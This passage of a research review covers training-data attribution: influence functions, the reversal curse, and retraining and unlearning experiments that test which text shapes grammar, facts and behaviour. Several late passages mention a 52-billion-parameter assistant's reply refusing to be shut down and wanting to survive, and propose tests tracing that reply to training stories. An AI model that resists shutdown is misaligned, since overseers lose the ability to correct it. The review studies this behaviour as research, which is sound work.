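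This hypothesis fits the finding that influence for simple facts lies mostly in the upper layers, but Grosse and colleagues only proposed it and did not test it. One test would be to train a transformer that reuses the same weights in every layer. If the hypothesis is right, facts should transfer between the two orders more easily in that model.

The formula for influence suggests a second reason, which applies even within one layer. If we ignore the curvature correction, the formula multiplies two similarities between a token in the query and a token in the training sentence. The first is the similarity of their activations, which reflect what the model has read so far. The second is the similarity of their output gradients, which depend on what the model has to predict.

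Suppose a good match counts as 0.9 and a poor one as 0.1. In the original order, the model reads about the presidency of Astrobia and then has to predict "Zorald", as in the query. Both the context and the prediction match well, so the contribution is $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. In the reversed sentence, the model has to predict the name before it has read anything about Astrobia, so only the prediction matches well and the contribution is $0.1\times0.9=0.09$. When it later has to predict the office after reading the name, both match poorly and the contribution is $0.1\times0.1=0.01$. Deleting the office from the reversed sentence would remove only this 0.01. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in the Astrobia scores.

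By the same reasoning, order matters even when a passage matches the query only in theme. For the passage to have much influence, its earlier text should resemble the query's prompt in some way, and its later text should resemble the completion. This may be one reason BM25 found sentences stating a fact more reliably than influence scores did in Chang and colleagues' study of fact tracing. BM25 ignores word order, so it can rank a sentence that states the fact in reverse order just as highly, even if training on that sentence would hardly help the model answer.

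Grosse and colleagues stress that their experiments concern influence functions, which describe small changes around the final weights, not training as a whole. A model might still learn to generalise across word orders through larger changes that a local estimate misses. They also left out the attention parameters and token embeddings, where some transfer could occur. Settling the question would require training a model and testing whether it generalises across word orders.

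### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran such a test at about the same time in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned language models on facts about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that random pairing kept the facts from contradicting or duplicating anything in the pretraining text.

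In one set of 30 facts, the name always came first, and in another, the description did. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, all in the same order. A third set contained other facts, stated in both orders in separate documents, so that the models could learn the general pattern that facts are reversible.

Berglund and colleagues then asked new questions in both directions. The first two rows of the table show how often the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) gave exactly the right answer.

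| Training text | Question in the trained order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Instructions pairing questions with answers | Above 80% | Below 7% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. In the reverse order, the model did no better than random guessing.

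The last row comes from a separate experiment with Llama-1 models of up to about 30 billion parameters. Some learned from instructions that gave the question first ("Answer this question with this answer"), and others from instructions that gave the answer first ("Answer with this when you see this question"). The researchers then asked 100 questions that the models had seen only in instructions. The models usually answered correctly if the instructions had put the question first. The researchers attribute the few correct answers from models trained on answer-first instructions to chance.

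They also tried several changes, including other training settings, a smaller Llama model and a dataset enlarged from 3,000 to 40,000 examples, but none made the models generalise to the reverse order.

An exact-match test could miss partial learning, since a model might find the right name more plausible without actually writing it. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared two probabilities after giving the model a description $d$:

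$$P(n\mid d)\quad\text{and}\quad P(n_r\mid d)$$

Here $n$ is the correct name and $n_r$ is a random name from the fine-tuning data. They detected no difference across 30 facts and three training runs for each model size.

This agrees closely with the Astrobia result. Seeing "Zorald Pfaff" in any sentence makes that name more probable, so comparing it with a name the model had never seen would have suggested some learning. Berglund and colleagues instead compared two names from the fine-tuning data, whose probabilities had risen by similar amounts. Their comparison therefore isolated the effect of the relation itself, which was too small to detect.

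Grosse called the result an experimental validation of his team's hypothesis from influence scores. It partly answers the concern about local estimates, because fine-tuning actually changes the weights and the reverse direction still failed. However, fine-tuning on a few thousand short documents differs from pretraining, which Berglund and colleagues did not test because of the cost. They cite the influence study as evidence that the curse occurs in pretraining too, so each study relies on the other for something it did not test. Berglund and colleagues also report more independent evidence from Allen-Zhu and Li, who found the same failure in models they trained from scratch on synthetic text.

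### Real celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 for the reversal curse with facts about real people. They asked it to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they then asked for the child of each parent, it succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son.

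The 79% covers all the parents, while the 33% covers only those GPT-4 had already identified. For those parents, it answered every question correctly in one direction and a third of them in the other.

This is weaker evidence for the curse than the experiments with invented facts. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. Several people may share a parent's name, which makes the reverse question harder for anyone. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, so the researchers tested Llama-1 models that had received no such training. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

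### What training leaves untouched

People often state the same fact in both orders, so a text that contains "A is B" makes "B is A" more likely to appear somewhere. Berglund and colleagues therefore expect a model that has fully learned this pattern to raise the probability of "B is A" after training on "A is B". They base this expectation on statistics because a language model learns to predict text and need not respect logic, even though "A is B" logically implies "B is A".

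The usual training objective does not directly reward inferring "B is A" from "A is B". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that training a model from left to right on "A is B" teaches it to predict B from a context containing A. Answering the reverse question requires predicting A from a context containing B, which the model is not trained to do on that sentence.

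A model that stores facts in a single table shows what happens next. Suppose the entry $W_{yx}$ controls how strongly the model predicts the word $y$ after reading $x$. When it trains on predicting $y$ from $x$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\log p(y\mid x)}{\partial W_{y'x'}}=0\quad\text{whenever }x'\neq x$$

Training on "Hawthorne" followed by "composer" changes only the entries the model uses after reading "Hawthorne". If the entries it uses after reading "composer" start at zero, they stay at zero, and the model gives Hawthorne and Barrington the same probability after "composer", however often it trained on the original sentence.

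*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model. Many weight matrices can fit the same training data, and the proof concerns the one that training tends towards, a tendency called implicit bias. Under the theorem's assumptions, training only on forward facts makes the weights from A to B nonzero and leaves those from B to A at zero. The correct answer to a reverse question then gets the same score as the wrong ones. This matches Berglund and colleagues' finding that the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

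A real transformer represents related words in overlapping ways rather than keeping each fact in its own table entry, so some learning could conceivably transfer from one direction to the other. The theorem shows why the standard objective alone need not produce this transfer, and the experiments suggest that the overlap helps very little in practice.

Training on more text only partly solves the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute the curse's persistence in models trained on trillions of tokens to Zipf's law, under which a few items are very common and most are rare. The training text will state who the first woman in space was many times in both orders, sometimes within one paragraph. A fact about an obscure person may appear only a few times, always with the same name first.

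### Training in both directions

Golovneva and colleagues therefore trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once in reverse, keeping chosen strings such as names intact. For example, "Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies" becomes "Abyssal Melodies composed Uriah Hawthorne" rather than "Melodies Abyssal composed Hawthorne Uriah". The reversed sentence is false when read as normal English, but it trains the model to predict the composer from the work.

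Models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. They also did better on standard tasks when both were trained on the same text, but reverse training used every word twice in that comparison, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training.

A different training objective can help without reversing the text. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, a model that learns to fill in gaps using the text on both sides. On reversed questions about facts that put the name first, GLM reached about 80% accuracy and Llama 0%. The two models differ in more than their objective, so this comparison does not show what caused the gap. The paper also introduces BICO, a fine-tuning method that raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points, which is better evidence that the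 form of training matters.

These remedies might teach a model that facts are reversible, or merely give it practice in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated this by comparing two ways of training models to reconstruct hidden words, using four sets of reversal tests. Models answered reverse questions correctly only if training had explicitly made them predict the entity the question asked for.

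They also examined the models' internal representations, partly with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. They found little evidence that the models stored a single version of a fact that worked in both directions. The results fitted separate entries for the forward and reverse facts. This is consistent with Grosse and colleagues' explanation that a transformer stores information about a name it reads separately from information about a name it predicts. The results also suggest that the remedies work by giving the model practice in the missing direction, not by making it infer one direction from the other.

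### Failing to learn and failing to recall

A model that cannot name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* may have learned nothing about the composer, or it may have learned the fact in a form that the question does not elicit. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct test of whether a model has deduced "B is A", because it might have deduced this and still not write it.

In their experiments, the largest GPT-3 model produced the matching description half the time when given a name, but it could never produce the name from the description. It had therefore stored facts in its weights that it could retrieve only from the name.

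The evidence suggests that the models never learned the reverse association, rather than learning it but failing to use it. Even a weak link from the description to the name should have made the correct name slightly more probable than a random one. The correct name was no more probable, although a test with 30 facts could miss a very small difference. The influence scores for Astrobia and gleem are consistent with this, because they measure changes in probability and could have detected learning too weak to change the model's answer.

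Models can, however, reverse a fact that appears in their prompt. Berglund and colleagues found that a model can easily name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* when the prompt states who composed it. Because the prompt contains both the name and the work, attention can carry information from one to the other without any change to the weights. Models can therefore infer "B is A" from "A is B" in a prompt, even though training on "A is B" does not teach them "B is A".

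This also lets a model work around the reversal curse. A model that reasons in writing could find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son by listing some actors, recalling each one's mother and checking for a match, using only the direction it learned. A multiple-choice question makes this easier because it supplies the candidates. A correct answer found this way would show that the model can search what it knows, but not that it had learned the reverse fact.

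### Whether current models still show it

Papers from 2026 still treat the reversal curse as a weakness of models trained from left to right, and the theory gives no reason to expect size alone to remove it. But GPT-4 is several generations old, so its 2023 results do not show how often current models fail on real facts. Reasoning before answering could hide many failures, and training on text that states facts in both orders would prevent others.

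Repeating the original questions would not settle this, because articles about the reversal curse, including the paper that introduced it, state that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise, and a recent model may have learned that direction from them. A fairer test would train a current model on newly invented facts in one order and ask about them in the other, first without reasoning and then with it. Comparing the probability the model gives the correct name with the probability it gives another name from the same training data would show whether the fact had transferred even partly.

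## Retraining without the influential text

Fine-tuning on invented facts confirmed one prediction that Grosse and colleagues made from influence scores. Most of their other findings come from reading lists of high-scoring passages. A stronger test is to remove influential text from the training data, retrain the model and measure what changes.

Someone reading a list of influential passages has to judge whether each one is relevant, but relevance doesn't reliably indicate influence. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the ten most influential sentences raised the probability of a correct answer more than sentences known to state the fact did. Retraining without a text measures its effect directly and covers the whole of training, whereas an influence score estimates a small adjustment to a finished model.

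Removing a single passage rarely has a measurable effect, so researchers remove thousands together. They also need a control group, because a model trained on less text may get worse at everything.

### Removing 60,000 influential sentences

Dai, Zhou and colleagues at Yale ran this kind of test on grammar in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They wanted to know how models learn a grammatical rule from sentences that do not contain the construction it governs. They trained five models of about 67 million parameters, which differed only in their random starting parameters, on 2.4 million sentences from English Wikipedia.

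The grammar tests came from BLiMP, a benchmark of paired sentences that are nearly identical except that only one is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence $x^+$ a higher probability than the ungrammatical sentence $x^-$. For each pair, Dai and colleagues computed the margin

$$m=\log p(x^+)-\log p(x^-)$$

and measured influence on the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$, averaged over several hundred pairs for each of 15 grammatical phenomena. A pair's gradient has weight $\sigma(-m)$ in this average. That is 0.5 for a pair on which the model is undecided and about 0.05 for one with a margin of 3, so the scores favour sentences that would help where the model's preference is weak.

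The researchers scored every training sentence with EK-FAC and divided each score by a measure of its gradient's size. They then used hand-written filters to discard the sentences that contained the phenomenon. From the rest, they removed the 60,000 most influential, about 2.5% of the training data. They trained a new model from the same starting parameters, with the same data order, and tested it on pairs they had not used for scoring.

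One control removed 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency. Another removed the 60,000 sentences that shared the most words with the test pairs according to BM25. The table gives average accuracy for seven of the phenomena. In each example, the ungrammatical version follows the slash.

| Example | All text | Random removed | BM25 removed | Influential removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
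| Carl cures those / that horses | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| The dress / dresses crumples | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
| Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself | 77.4% | 77.9% | 77.3% | 61.7% |
| Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| No man has revealed more than / at least 5 forks | 74.6% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 40.1% |
| It's herself who Karen criticized / criticized Karen | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |
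| Should I / I should ever join | 31.0% | 33.0% | 22.8% | 3.7% |

Removing the influential sentences hurt performance more than removing random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences with the most shared words usually changed little.

Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on any other phenomenon by a median of only 0.3 points. The method had therefore found sentences that mattered for a particular phenomenon, not just sentences that were useful in general.

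The largest drops need a different interpretation from the smaller ones, because a model with 6.3% accuracy picks the wrong sentence far more often than the 50% expected from random guessing. It may pick "who criticized Karen" just because that word order is more common. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that where a model had barely learned the rule, removing the influential text may only have changed which of BLiMP's sentence templates it favoured.

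The results are clearer for the seven phenomena on which the original models scored above 85%. For these, the extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 11.7 points, with a median of 7.7. Even these losses are substantial. For pairs like "those horses", the error rate was about 6% after random removal and about 14% after removal of the influential text.

For the five phenomena that appeared in enough sentences, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 sentences containing the phenomenon. This did less damage than removing the influential sentences that lacked it. However, they chose the sentences containing the phenomenon at random and left 13% to 87% of such sentences in the data, so the comparison does not show that direct examples matter less.

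These experiments give stronger evidence that the scores identify influential sentences than that the sizes of the scores are accurate. For two phenomena, the researchers also removed only the top 20,000 sentences, which caused about 60% as much damage as removing all 60,000. A useful ranking would produce that pattern, but they did not test whether the scores predicted how much damage each removal would cause.

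### Likeness in structure

The influential sentences shared little vocabulary with the test pairs. Their average BM25 score was 1.15 to 1.33 times that of the matched random sentences, and about half that of the sentences chosen for word overlap.

The influential sentences were a closer match in grammar. Dai and colleagues split each filter into the structural conditions a sentence had to meet, such as having a reflexive pronoun whose verb has a subject, and counted how many each sentence met. For the 11 phenomena where this measure could vary, influential sentences met the conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

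In one test pair, the model should prefer "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves" to the same sentence ending in "itself". An influential training sentence for this phenomenon was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." The two sentences share few words besides "themselves", but in both the pronoun must agree with the subject. The training sentence lacks the relative clause, so the filter did not classify it as a direct example.

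Some of the likeness comes from the filters, a few of which removed a construction only when it contained words from BLiMP's lists. Because "products" was not on the list of nouns, "those products" counted as indirect evidence for "those horses", even though the construction is the same. Such cases make the remaining sentences look closer in structure and further away in vocabulary. The researchers did not check a sample by hand to see how common these cases were.

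### Starting from a known property

Sindlinger and colleagues started by choosing a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. They trained one model on all the text and another on the same text with everything containing that property removed. If only the first model passed a test of the property, the removed text was probably responsible, and they could check whether influence scores identified that text.

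They trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each test sentence, they ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct version and on the incorrect one:

$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z)=\mathcal{I}(z,s^+)-\mathcal{I}(z,s^-)$$

The researchers also scaled every gradient to the same length. The table shows how removal affected accuracy in the models trained on the most text. It also shows what share of the top ten sentences had the property, using whichever of three scoring methods gave the highest share.

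| Property | Accuracy with the text | Accuracy without it | Top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few / all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| "Which girls ran / ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| "I'm not playing / I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself / herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and open text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
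| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

These shares cover only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. Where the share for a property was low, the other sentences in the top ten could still be related to the test item. For "the boy hurt himself", many of them had a related construction, as in "the boy hurt his knee".

BM25 did better than influence on the reflexive pronouns, scoring perfectly. But the two test sentences differ only in words such as "himself" and "herself", so taking the difference between their BM25 scores amounts to searching for the right pronoun. This finds sentences with the construction effectively, but it doesn't show whether those sentences taught the model anything.

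Facts were harder to isolate. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that named both entities in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that named only one. Accuracy fell by less than four percentage points, and only 52 facts in the mixed-text models and 261 in the Wikipedia models went from right to wrong. Removal sometimes helped by eliminating a competing answer. Without text about Warsaw, for example, the model could more easily choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

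For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences that the K-FAC method ranked in the top ten named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. A sentence that mentions Paris but not France can still make "Paris" a more likely answer, and such sentences are far more common than those naming both. Similarly, in the word-order tests, the invented president's name alone accounted for all the influence of the reversed sentence.

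Scaling gradients to the same length removes one kind of irrelevant match but may introduce another. About 22% of the top sentences here were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." In a very short text, one name makes up much of the gradient, so scaling can push the text up the list.

### Small models and shared words

The grammar results seem to conflict with the 2023 finding by Grosse and colleagues that smaller models respond mainly to shared words. Their small model had 810 million parameters, about 12 times as many as Dai and colleagues' models, yet the latter drew on sentences that shared structure with the tests but relatively few words.

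The studies scored different things, which may explain much of the gap. The log-probability of a sentence is a sum over its tokens, so the margin between two sentences is

$$m=\sum_t\log p(x^+_t\mid x^+_{<t})-\sum_t\log p(x^-_t\mid x^-_{<t})$$

In the difference in log-probability between "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", the terms for "Carl" and "cures" cancel. Making only those words more probable therefore doesn't raise a training sentence's influence score. Grosse and colleagues scored the log-probability of a whole completion, so any phrase a passage shared with the completion could raise its score.

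Suppose one passage repeats a phrase found in both the correct and incorrect versions of a sentence, and raises the log-probability of each by 0.05. A second passage uses the correct construction and raises the log-probability of only the correct version, by 0.01. The first passage would score five times higher than the second if scored by its effect on the correct version alone, but it would score zero if scored by its effect on the difference between the two log-probabilities.

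The contrast cannot be the whole explanation. When Sindlinger and colleagues scored only the correct sentence, the rankings changed little for "there are", for "which" questions and for facts. The rankings changed much more for reflexive pronouns and words such as "anymore", where the correct sentence alone did not reliably bring up the property.

Both 2026 studies also normalised the gradients, which keeps out some of the irrelevant text that may have filled the 2023 lists for the 810 million parameter model. Dai and colleagues then averaged over hundreds of test pairs that share the same grammar but use different nouns and verbs, so the averaging favours structure over vocabulary.

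Grammatical structure is also a simpler kind of likeness than a shared theme. A small model can learn from millions of sentences that verbs agree with their subjects, yet connect a refusal to be shut down only with passages that repeat its phrases. The 2026 results are therefore compatible with the 2023 trend, but they weaken the claim that small models learn only from shared words. Sindlinger and colleagues even found a hint of the same trend for reflexive pronouns. In models trained on less text, more of the most influential sentences contained the exact construction, and related constructions became more common with scale.

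Contrasting queries could test the trend in larger models. Researchers could pair the assistant's refusal to be shut down with a reply that consents in almost the same words, then rank passages by the difference in their influence on the two replies. Passages that merely contain "continue existing" should then rank much lower. If the small and large models still had different lists, shared wording would be a much less likely explanation.

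### Pooling scores for a larger model

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model closer in size to those of 2023. Its developer, Ai2, has published its training data. They considered scores for single documents too noisy to interpret, so they sorted documents into 576 categories, each combining one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats, and averaged the scores within each category.

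Averaging helps because errors partly cancel. If each document's score has an independent error of size $\sigma$, the error in the average of $n$ documents is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Matlin and colleagues aimed for 10,000 documents per category, which would make the error 100 times smaller. But averaging cannot remove a bias that affects every document in a category, such as the tendency of short texts to score highly.

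They scored about 5.7 million documents against four benchmarks, using Chang and colleagues' method for tracing facts. The text that scored highly for SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, differed from the text that did so for the others. Its category scores had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those of each of the other three benchmarks, which had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Its highest-scoring category was text about literature in a customer-support format, which contains a lot of dialogue and direct address.

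Training a 7 billion parameter model from scratch for each test would have cost far too much, so the researchers used unlearning, which trains the finished model a little further so that it loses what it gained from chosen documents. For each of the 24 topics, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random ones from the same topic.

On SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, unlearning influential documents lowered accuracy by a median of 1.60 percentage points more than unlearning random ones. The extra loss was 0.20 points on a test of science and mathematics knowledge and 0.17 on one of social-science knowledge, both too small to distinguish clearly from zero. On ARC-Challenge, a test of science reasoning, unlearning influential documents lowered accuracy by 0.26 points less than unlearning random ones, according to Matlin and colleagues. Ai2's *How a Georgia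 Tech team used the open Olmo stack* mentions the drop in social reasoning but not the results for the other three benchmarks.

The unlearning results are weaker evidence than the grammar experiments. The effects are small, and removing something from a trained model may not have the same result as training it without those documents. Matlin and colleagues found similar selective damage in two other open models with 7 billion parameters, but the influential categories differed across models and their training data.

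Single scores for the 52 billion parameter model are noisy, so the rank of any one passage is weak evidence. This applies to the passage about the man in the desert, which ranked second for the shutdown exchange. Testing whether fiction as a whole scores higher than news or legal text would be more reliable. The 2023 scans covered enough passages to do this by pooling scores, with millions in total, but Grosse and colleagues mostly presented individual examples.

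### Disagreement between methods

A different method might have produced a completely different list. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 ways of scoring training examples. Some used gradients, including one version of influence functions, and others used a model's internal activations, separate text-embedding models or shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents in each case.

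Methods from different families ranked the documents very differently. Even within the gradient family, plain gradient similarity and influence functions had a negligible rank correlation on average. Yet one method's scores could often predict which of two documents the other would rank higher.

These two results look contradictory, but the prediction test allowed the order to be reversed. For each test example, Schoenegger and Roth fitted a simple classifier to the difference between two documents' scores, and it could learn that a higher score under one method meant a lower rank under the other. Its accuracy should be roughly

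$$\frac{1+|\tau|}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. An accuracy of 0.75 therefore needs a correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5. If the average correlation is close to zero, the two methods must agree on some test examples and rank documents in roughly the opposite order on others. In that case, one method could not stand in for the other unless researchers knew which examples were reversed.

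Random documents are a hard test because most probably have little influence on any given example. The 2023 conclusions depend on the few highest scores out of millions, where methods might give more similar results. Schoenegger and Roth also used a simpler approximation than EK-FAC and studied only fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters.

Sindlinger and colleagues made a comparison closer to the 2023 method. They scored the same sentences with EK-FAC in two ways, compressing either the queries to rank 32, as Grosse and colleagues did, or the training gradients. The query-compression scores had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with scores from the other schemes, although the schemes started from closely related formulas. The share of top ten sentences with the right property differed much less. Compressing the queries was never the best option, but it trailed the best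 by at most 6 percentage points.

That test covered only 16 query pairs per phenomenon, but it suggests that details of the calculation can reorder individual passages without much changing the kind of passage that ranks near the top. The 2023 claims about kinds of text are therefore probably more reliable than the exact rankings for the 52 billion parameter model.

### Chance variation between training runs

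Retraining is itself an imperfect standard because results vary between training runs, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues described. In the grammar experiments, accuracy on sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized" had a standard deviation of 8.7 points across the five models before any sentences were removed. Removing random sentences sometimes raised accuracy, by about 3 points in one case.

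If removing 60,000 sentences lowers a model's score by 12 points, the average drop per sentence is 0.0002 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, researchers would need more than a billion runs with the sentence and a billion without it to reduce the random error in the difference to the size of that effect. Removing a large group of sentences produces an effect large enough to detect, and Dai and colleagues reduced the noise further by giving each pair of models the same starting parameters and data order.

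Sindlinger and colleagues trained with only one random seed. Their paired models had the same starting parameters but saw the data in different orders. Some of the 52 and 261 facts that the second model got wrong may therefore have changed because of the order rather than the missing text. That would lower the share of top sentences naming both entities, even if the influence scores were accurate.

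Grosse and colleagues likewise studied one model of each size, so part of the difference between the models' lists of influential text could come from chance variation between training runs instead of size. This is more of a concern for small irregularities, such as the weak results for the 6.4 billion parameter model in the crowdworker study, than for the broad contrast between the smallest and largest models. Training several small models with different seeds would show how much of a list stays the same when only the seed changes.

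### Effects of groups

Scoring passages one at a time can also miss their combined effect. Copies of a fact can substitute for one another, but a model may also learn something only from several passages together, as when one introduces a name that another uses. Adding their separate scores would then give the wrong total.

*data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example of fine-tuning data that can stand in for other data. The researchers trained OLMo 3 7B on narrow slices of its usual fine-tuning data, such as only coding examples. The resulting models still showed many of the broad behaviours that the full data produced. The researchers' best guess is that almost any of the data moved the model into acting as an assistant, and that the behaviours came with this shift rather than from a small number of examples. Refusing requests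 was the main exception and seemed much easier to filter out.

Retraining without the novel about Hal and the rest of the top 500 passages might hardly change the assistant's reply about wanting to survive, because thousands of other stories contain characters who want to live. In that case, the influence scores could still be correct estimates for each passage, but it would be wrong to conclude that the reply came from the highest-scoring passages.

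In the grammar experiments, by contrast, removing 2.5% of the sentences caused clear damage that the rest of the corpus did not make up for. Influence was also fairly concentrated in the 22-billion-parameter model from 2023, so removing a small share of the training text might have a large effect at that scale too. But a much larger corpus probably contains more substitutes for the removed text.

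### Influence that changes during training

The same passage may help at one stage of training and have no effect, or do harm, at another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) traces influence stage by stage, whereas the 2023 study used only the final model.

For example, early in training, a passage about robins could help a model learn that birds have wings, which would make a correct sentence about a penguin's wings more probable. Once the model has learned this, the same passage may mainly strengthen the link between birds and flying, which would make "penguins cannot fly" less probable. A score computed at the end of training would capture only the later effect.

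In the grammar experiments, Dai and colleagues computed their scores from trained models, each taken at the point in training where it predicted new text best, but they left the sentences out of the new runs from the start. Leaving them out still caused specific damage. A score from late in training can therefore identify text that mattered to training as a whole, at least for grammar in small models.

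Those models had been trained on every sentence about 14 to 17 times when the scores were computed. Large language models usually train on most of their text far fewer times, so a passage from early in pretraining may have left little trace in the final gradients. The 52 billion parameter model could have learned what a self-preserving machine is like from one set of stories and refined the wording of its replies with another. Its scores would then mostly reflect whichever text could still change the reply at the end of training.

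The main obstacle to checking influence scores by retraining is the amount of computing it takes. Dai and colleagues used about 190 GPU-hours to compute their scores, but about 5,700 hours on faster chips to train 275 small models, and say the same check would be infeasible for them at a larger scale. Starting from a saved model takes much less computing than training from scratch. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes such a test on Olmo-3-7B, which repeated only mid-training, a later stage of training, with edited data. In the original mid-training data, 83% of the artificial reasoning examples began with the word "Okay". The edit made the word "Chicken" prompt the model to reason. The runs started from the same saved model and used the same data order and random seed.

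A similar test could check whether replies like the shutdown refusal become less probable when the top-ranked passages about AI are removed from the last part of pretraining. It would need several seeds and a control that removes random passages instead, and it would miss the effect of anything the model had learned before the saved checkpoint.
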